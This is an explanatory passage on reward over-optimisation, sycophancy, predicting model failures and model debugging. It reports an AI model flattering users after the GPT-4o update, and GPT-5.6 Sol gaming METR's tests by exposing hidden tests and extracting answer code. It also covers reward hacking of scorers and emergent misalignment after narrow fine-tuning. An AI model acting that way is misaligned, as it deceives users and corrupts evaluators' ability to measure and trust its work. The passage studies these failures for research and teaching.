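The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it may be wrong about responses unlike the ones people compared. The comparisons are also imperfect, since people may prefer a pleasant or confident response to a true one.

For programming tasks, developers can use unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected result. These tests are also proxies, because a program has many requirements and, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, its tests check only some of them. A sorting function that just stores the answers to the five lists in its tests will pass, but it will fail on a sixth list. Where no such check exists, developers may have a language model judge each response against a list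 of criteria, called a rubric. The reward then depends on the choice of criteria and on the judge's mistakes.

### Measuring the damage with a simulated judge

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Measuring how quickly this happens with a reward model requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of responses, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores, which they called gold scores, as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

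One way to optimise for a proxy score is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The other way is reinforcement learning, which, unlike best-of-n selection, changes the model's weights.

Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the model's behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, divide its probability after optimisation by its probability before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that the optimised system gives. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and 4 if responses have become about 55 times as likely (e⁴, as a geometric average). For best-of-n, it follows from n alone. The selection multiplies the probability of a response by nuⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the model's responses with a lower proxy score,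 and averaging the logarithm gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains that this is, in general, an upper bound. For example, if a model always gives the same response, picking among n copies changes nothing and the true divergence is 0.

### The gold score rises and then falls

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple curve,

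R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. They scaled R so that the original model's responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain wears away. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values.

| Responses sampled (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
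| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at 148 samples, and at 22,000 it is no higher than it was at six. The proxy score keeps rising, because adding responses to a pool can't lower the highest score in it. Someone who saw only the proxy score would choose the largest number of samples they could generate.

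Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. That is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it. For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons improved gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not make over-optimisation worse. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the KL divergence small. In these experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution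 that this last result may depend on their training settings.

### Why it doesn't just level off

Random errors in the proxy would not produce this curve. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. A response whose proxy score is 3 above average then has an expected gold score only 1.5 above average, because on average half of its lead is noise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. But the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, at half the rate, so with noise of this kind, harder selection improves the gold score less than the proxy score suggests but does not lower it on average.

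Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to distribution shift. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the comparisons used to train the reward model, so it learns to score longer answers higher. It would pass an i.i.d. test despite using this shortcut. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in those comparisons, and the extra length no longer makes them better. The camera-trap classifier failed when someone moved the camera, but here the optimisation itself causes the shift, towards responses that the proxy overrates.

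A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can be misleading about how well it will work in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models consistently did better on validation tasks than models that gave only a score, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers used the reward models to train language models.

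### What later work confirms and revises

The true score does not always rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n, it has at most one turning point. It can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. In a simple example from Wahi, the true score never falls because the proxy overrates every response by the same amount and so still ranks them perfectly.

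The problem can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model directly on the human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation, so length can't be the only feature involved.

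Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If the true scores of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the original model can be at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and 1,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, so moving the model further than K = 7.6 cannot raise this limit. A million comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

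Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, a curve in √(ln M) accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the peak score, although ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The formula describes the height of the peak but not the fall after it. They have not tested it with human preferences or by training a language model on the reward.

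One remedy is to pause training periodically, collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found rapid over-optimisation even with such updates. Its simplest reward model, which predicted only a number, became unreliable within 200 training steps in every round. A version that also learned from an expert model's written feedback was more robust.

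The same pattern appears with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to satisfy medical rubrics as judged by the inexpensive model GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on a separate set of medical questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

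A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, so strictness alone can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose. Yang and colleagues accept that the stronger judge's errors could change as the responses change, but they found that responses late in training had become repetitive and template-like. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the decline in science scores from 21.5 points to 16.4.

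In a small experiment on legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) found that training on an automatic reward lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points. Of 320 held-out questions, the answers to 141 changed from right to wrong, and only four changed from wrong to right. The answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

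In Gao and colleagues' simulation the labels were right by definition, but human preferences can be a poor guide even when a reward model predicts them perfectly. One common fault is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight preference for agreement can grow during training. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of training is

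new probability ∝ old probability × exp(λr),

where r is the reward and λ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose that a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its responses, and that every such response scores 0.5 higher than every response that corrects the user. With λ = 4, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e², or 7.4, and the model agrees 65% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues used real reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as their theory predicts.

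OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

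The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and it changed the use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

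Before release, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It later said this was the wrong decision.

The user trial was weak evidence because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers' impressions did not depend on those ratings.

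### When a model exploits the scorer

Automatic scoring avoids human raters' bias toward flattery, but a model may find a way to pass without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

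METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how these attempts were scored.

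| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That result is too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model for work it did not do, and discarding them leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three results robust, but it judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it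 changed no conclusions as a result.

The evaluation doesn't establish where the models' tendency to cheat came from, and METR notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks also affects how often they do it. Training on automatically scored tasks is a plausible cause, because an exploit that passes the tests earns the same reward as a real solution. Tests can also fail in the opposite way, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests rejected correct repairs.

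### Why training can do more damage than selection

Best-of-n selection is much like choosing a model by its test score, because in both cases part of the winner's lead is luck. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Aouad and colleagues trace the √K in their formula to earlier work on the bias from repeatedly analysing the same data, which also causes adaptive overfitting.

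Selection can only return a response that is already in the pool. Suppose that one response in a million exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets the highest possible score. The best of 148 responses will be an exploit about once in 7,000 prompts. Suppose also that the exploit's reward is 5 higher than any other response's, and train with λ = 4. The formula for the ideal result multiplies the odds of the exploit by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the trained model produces it more than 99% of the time. Training can reach this result only if it samples the exploit, but a long run samples a great many responses, and each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely.

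That doesn't make training more harmful in every case. As Wahi argues, how far a method moves the model does not determine the harm, because a scorer may have a serious flaw close to the model's ordinary behaviour. If one response in ten is an exploit that the scorer prefers, the highest-scoring of 20 responses will be an exploit 88% of the time, without any training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. Rewriting a model's standing instructions can also exploit a scorer. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's approval of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

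The effects of a flawed scorer are harder to undo after training than after best-of-n. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, so replacing the scorer is enough to remove the flaw's effect on later responses. After reinforcement learning, the exploit is in the model's weights, so the model can keep using it on new prompts even after the developer corrects the scorer.

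## How well can people predict where a model will fail?

Pathological failures would do less harm if people could foresee them, because developers could test the inputs likely to cause them and users could avoid those inputs. Nobody can try every input, so people look at what a model gets right and infer what else it will get right. This inference often fails for models, though it works fairly well for people, since someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions.

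### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

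For most random pairs of questions, the respondents did not revise their estimates. Revisions were more common when the questions seemed related. A fine-tuned BERT model predicted from the text of the two questions whether people would change their minds, with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right.

Respondents' revised predictions could still be wrong. Those who saw a model correctly track three football players as they swapped positions became more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question. Llama-2 70B, an open model, got the first question right and the second wrong.

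When users misjudge what a model can do, a more capable model can perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users realise this and give it nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After seeing it solve a hard calculus problem, its users give it all three kinds of question in equal numbers. The second model can do more, but it gets only 67% of its questions right, while the first gets 100% right.

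To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's beliefs in a way that allows for the cost of mistakes. Let y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and let b be a person's estimate of the chance that it will. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

and the researchers rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. The constant α is the cost of relying on a wrong answer, relative to the benefit of relying on a right one. A sensible person uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

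At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the highest score of eight models, 0.569. At a threshold of 99%, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, had the highest, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only 0.013, and the beliefs came from the BERT model rather than from people who had used either system. The similarity among all eight scores is more informative. At α = 99, the score is almost entirely the average of 1 − b over the questions the model got wrong. A score between 0.38 and 0.39 therefore means that, on average, the simulated user put the chance that a wrong answer was right at a little over 60%, whichever model produced it.

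In a smaller study with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues compared predictions about language models with predictions about people. When respondents were confident that a person would answer correctly, that person usually did, but their confidence was less reliable when they predicted a language model's answers.

### Expecting models to find hard what people find hard

People make these errors partly because they use their knowledge of other people to predict where a model will fail. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to a sample of people. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people got 67%, but ChatGPT did no worse on the problems that people found hard than on the rest.

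Other participants then predicted the results. For every 10 points harder a problem was for people, they lowered their estimate by 6.5 points if a person was answering and by 3.2 points if ChatGPT was. The correct adjustment for ChatGPT was zero. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, although the two failures were equally informative.

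Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems to either a person or an AI and saw the result each time. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on the easy ones and 23% on the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use people for easy problems and the AI for hard ones, but 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for both. When the researchers removed the AI's name and other humanlike features and presented it as a "black box", only 15% did so. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

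Dreyfuss and Raux also found the pattern among parents who saw mistakes by a real advice chatbot. If someone asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about baby food, but it is a mistake a person might make. Afterwards, 49% of parents who saw the more reasonable errors asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. The chatbot answered most questions accurately, so its strange mistakes gave a misleading impression of its overall quality.

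People also tend to expect an AI to be about equally good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 participants answered trivia questions and estimated how another person or an AI had done on the same questions. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI's results to vary less than a person's between subjects such as art history and maths. They also expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat their score by 0.8.

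Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people's confidence in an AI assistant carries over from one kind of task to another. Their 240 participants used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, and its accuracy differed between the three. A participant who ended one task with 10 points more confidence began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, if Bayes' rule would lower someone's estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 65%, a person revising at half that rate would lower it only to 72.5%.

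A model's success at one task is evidence about how it will do at another if the two abilities tend to go together, so users can reasonably carry over some confidence. How much depends on how closely the abilities go together in models, which few users have any way to know.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less evidence that people judge models by human standards. In the experiment, 577 participants saw an AI tool make errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams it drew, then bid for the chance to use the tool. The average bids were $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that chance could explain, although the researchers had predicted that errors on simple diagrams would put people off more. They suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar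 pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. In this experiment, the errors depended on the diagram's size, a pattern much easier to notice than those in most real failures.

### Do people and models fail on the same questions?

Judging a model by human standards would work if models failed where people do. Measuring whether they do requires a correction for chance, because two test-takers who each get 90% of the questions right will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them, even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's κ makes this correction, and researchers who apply it to right and wrong answers call the result error consistency.

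*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) provides evidence that people and language models make errors on many of the same problems. People and several models attempted 160 problems that required finding the best explanation for something. The share of people who solved a problem correlated at 0.67 with the share of models that did. On problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, people were right 48.7% of the time, about what they would get by guessing.

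That correlation compares averages over many people and many models, which hides most of the individual differences. The study also reports that people correctly answered 82.5% of the problems DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% of those it failed. Given the overall human accuracy of 78.8%, R1 must have solved about 89% of the problems. An average person and R1 would then both succeed or both fail on about 79% of them. Chance alone would give 73%, so κ is only about 0.24. A person who expects R1 to fail on the problems they fail themselves will do only slightly better than chance.

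Other studies have found questions that are easy for people and hard for models. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people correctly answered with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch". Overall scores would not have helped people predict this error, because systems built on language models had scored over 90% in a quiz competition, far above people.

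More recent models also judge some things differently from people in ways that all of them share. *CogGym* (2026) describes a task in which people see a few numbers produced by an unknown program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. After 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that every number so far was odd. Their answer is defensible, and the researchers picked this case because the disagreement was so large, but it shows that agreement among several models doesn't mean people will agree with them.

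A model can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. A student who can define a concept can usually apply it, partly because students learn definitions by working through examples. A model can learn definitions and applications from different texts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research on "Potemkin understanding", in which models pass tests about a concept and then fail to use it. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model could predict some facts about the people in a data set well and others on the same subject badly. The model's ratings of its own skill were a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance.

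Even a single task has too many possible inputs for anyone to inspect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in wording, length or formatting can change whether a model succeeds. If a request can vary in 30 ways, with two options for each, it has over a billion versions, and testing a thousand of them covers only about one in a million.

A language model's internal activity contains some information about whether it will fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on this activity, recorded before the models had written anything, and the classifiers could predict whether a model would solve a maths or programming problem. The difficulty they detected was specific to each model and differed systematically from human judgements of difficulty, and a user who sees only the question has no access to it.

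### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In a later test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

A natural explanation is that models overlook unstated requirements. To test this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, also asked questions in which the requirement did not apply. A model might recommend driving to a car wash because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving in general. Asking instead about buying a gift card at the car wash distinguishes the two, because that errand doesn't require the car.

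The researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions that differed by a tiny edit, such as replacing a heavy couch with a lamp. They kept only pairs where human raters agreed that the edit reversed the right answer. They measured selectivity, which is how often a model chose the more demanding option when the requirement applied, minus how often it chose that option when the requirement didn't apply. A model that always chose the demanding option would have a selectivity of 0. The table gives the results for four of the ten models and for the raters.

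| | Chose the demanding option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

All ten models missed a real requirement, the mistake in the car-wash question, less often than they chose the demanding option when there was no need for it. Someone who had generalised from the car-wash question would therefore have predicted the wrong kind of failure. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions.

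The original explanation holds for one kind of requirement, where an object must be at the destination. On a separate set of 500 questions, 14 models averaged 61.5% correct on questions with this kind of requirement, compared with 82–93% for other kinds, such as whether the shop offers the service.

A correct answer to the car-wash question was also a poor guide to a model's accuracy on the larger set. Li and colleagues tested seven open models at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both errands, and the need for the car only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six models still preferred walking at 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. On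 the larger set, it had the lowest accuracy of the 14 models when a requirement applied.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A model's behaviour is even harder to predict after further training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming answers that contained security flaws. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this could make a model give harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society, which have nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

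Someone who read the training data would expect the model to write insecure code but would have little reason to check its views on society. A standard safety test might not reveal the change, because the model could still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Later work produced the same effect in three families of open models, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained a separate model on each of these topics, then asked each model 168 questions about other subjects, eight times per question. Misaligned answers made up 26.8% of the medical model's responses, 34.5% of the financial model's and 27.3% of the sports model's.

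The harmful content of the training data may not explain every such result. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, fine-tuned models on two sets of harmless but unusual preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. By the usual criterion, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers were misaligned. An earlier study that trained models on deliberately harmful code found a rate of 4.0%. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model learned something general from the harm in its training data, unless the researchers also trained a comparison model on similar but harmless data. The rates near 30% are much harder to dismiss, although those researchers used different questions.

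The effect is also far worse on some questions than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Like the predictions of success in maths and programming, these depend on measurements that a person reading the training data doesn't have.

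### The tank that probably never was

When nobody foresees a failure, people explain it afterwards, and a plausible explanation can spread without any evidence. The best-known example is a story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network seemed to work perfectly until somebody noticed that it had learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones.

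*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation by the writer Gwern, concludes that the tank incident probably never happened. Gwern and others looked for an original source for more than five years and found only people citing one another. The collected versions go back to 1992, with two related anecdotes from the 1960s, and they contradict each other. In some, the network is trained to distinguish tanks from empty forest, and in others American tanks from Russian ones or real tanks from plywood copies. Depending on the version, it actually learns to detect the weather, the angle of the shadows, how the film was developed, or the trees.

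The versions differ even on how the fault was discovered. In one, the network passes a test on held-out photographs and fails only when the Pentagon tries it. In another, it fails on the first new set of photographs. The two versions therefore support different lessons about whether an ordinary test can catch such a fault.

Gwern thinks the story probably began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speculative question at a conference about some early neural network research. The researchers had built their data set to avoid the problem, but people retelling the story came to describe the possible failure as one that had happened.

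A newer story has begun to change in the same way. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, to study whether people would notice the fault. By 2017, a writer was presenting it as a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident.

Gwern thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger from biased data. Even if the story is false, such failures do occur, as the pneumonia network showed. The pneumonia case has better evidence because Zech and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the pneumonia rates. One version of the tank story also describes a test, in which the system responded to other vehicles in the same forests and missed tanks in the desert, but Gwern found no original source for that version.

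### Can people learn to predict failures?

People can get better at predicting a model's failures if someone tells them what to look for. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would rely on GPT-3.5 for each of a set of questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at predicting failures.

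An earlier study used the same descriptions and found no benefit, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. Someone who rightly distrusts the model on a question may still not know the answer, so that measure can miss what people have learned about the model. The new result also has weaknesses, because the participants were doctoral students and their friends, and seeing the same questions twice may have helped them.

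The lessons also made some predictions worse. Participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants had matched questions in the latter two subjects to descriptions that did not clearly apply. A person with a list of known weaknesses still has to judge which new questions it covers.

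A list of failure patterns is also hard to obtain. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could recover patterns the researchers already knew about, and had another model rate each match from 1 to 5. A simple method, which showed GPT-4o all the failed questions and asked what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the data. The method that had produced the descriptions for the earlier study never scored above 3.1 under the same conditions, so some of what that study's participants learned may have been wrong.

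## Why debug a model, and what can behavioural tests find?

A model that relies on a shortcut can still score well on a test, and people cannot predict failures well enough to make up for what the test misses. Finding a model's systematic faults before it goes into use therefore takes a deliberate search. Researchers call the work of finding, explaining and correcting these faults model debugging, a term borrowed from software engineering. It usually starts with behavioural tests, which check a model's outputs on chosen inputs and need no access to its weights.

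### The argument for debugging

*Debugging Machine Learning Models*, a 2019 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, made an early case for debugging models. People were using models for decisions about jobs, bail, parole and loans, and the workshop argued that developers need to find and correct systematic mistakes before deployment. Software engineers already had rigorous tools for finding bugs and for proving that a program meets its specification. Those tools are not foolproof, but they make software more reliable, and machine learning had no equivalent.

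In *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, Hall and Burt (2019), a data scientist and a lawyer, addressed a similar argument to companies. Besides wrong answers, they worry that a model may discriminate, that an attacker may extract personal data from it, and that it may perform worse as the incoming data change. The usual measures of accuracy can miss all three problems, so Hall and Burt recommend testing a model the way programmers test code.

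One of their methods is to invent inputs and see what the model predicts. In their example, they tried this on a model of credit-card default and found that low payments in the two most recent months produced strikingly high probabilities of default. The search shows how the model behaves, but not whether the behaviour is a fault. Low payments are a good reason to expect default, and someone has to decide how much two of them should raise the predicted probability.

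A model can have bugs even without a full specification, though a sceptic could argue that a model with no specification only has outputs that somebody dislikes. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, define a failure as incorrect behaviour "with respect to the requirements", and a partial specification is enough to supply a requirement. For example, a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing should give the same answer whichever question comes first. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that reversing the order changed the answers of two such models for 4.4% and 2.2% of pairs.

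The objection still has some force where people disagree about the requirement, because no test can settle who is right. For example, a developer interviewed by Balayn and colleagues pointed out that the line between a kitchen and a dining room depends on the person and the culture.

Better models may still need debugging. In a small test, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared BERT with its successor RoBERTa, which had stronger general training. On sentence pairs built to expose a reliance on shared words, BERT scored 52.4% and RoBERTa 74.5%. But when the same two kinds of network learned to detect toxic comments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, three points below BERT's. Better training had largely removed one shortcut and left another in place. Both models are small and old, so this result alone can't show whether the same is true of frontier models. However, the sycophantic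 GPT-4o update and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating both occurred in leading models of their time.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gave a third answer in the title of her talk at the ICLR workshop, "Don't debug your black box, replace it". Hall and Burt partly agree. They recommend interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and note that people can edit some of these directly. An interpretable model is a practical alternative for a table of loan applications, but much less so for photographs, where nobody can write down the rule for classifying them.

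### Ruling out faults in the training code

An ordinary program often crashes when it contains a mistake, but training code usually keeps running, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explained in his 2019 blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*. Suppose a network is being trained to tell whether an arrow points left or right, and the program mirrors half of the pictures to add variety. If the programmer forgets to swap the labels of the mirrored pictures, the network may learn to recognise them and reverse its answer. It will still work fairly well, but not as well as it should.

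This makes poor results hard to interpret. In *Techniques for debugging neural networks*, the machine-learning engineer jbetker (2023) describes the daily difficulty of telling a bad idea from a badly implemented one, since even a deeply flawed network often does better than chance.

Karpathy's remedy is a series of small experiments whose results the programmer can predict. One is to check the loss before training starts. An untrained network with ten classes should give each a probability of about 1/10, so its cross-entropy loss should be close to −ln(1/10), or about 2.3. A very different loss means something is already wrong.

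Another check is to train the network on a single batch of as few as two examples until the loss is close to zero. Networks can memorise 50,000 random labels, so one that cannot memorise two examples almost certainly has a bug. Passing this check does not show that the labels are correct.

A comparison with a trivial baseline can reveal wrong labels. The programmer replaces every input with zeros and trains again, so that the network can learn only how common each label is. If the real inputs give no better results on held-out data, the network has learned nothing useful from them. This test would catch a script that pairs each photograph with the label of the next one, provided the photographs are in random order. The network could memorise the wrong pairs in the training set but would do no better than the baseline on new photographs.

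Karpathy also recommends looking at the data just before it enters the network, by turning the numbers back into pictures and labels. Even when the original files are fine, the program that loads them may swap the red and blue channels or crop out the object. He reports that he has found problems this way more times than he can count.

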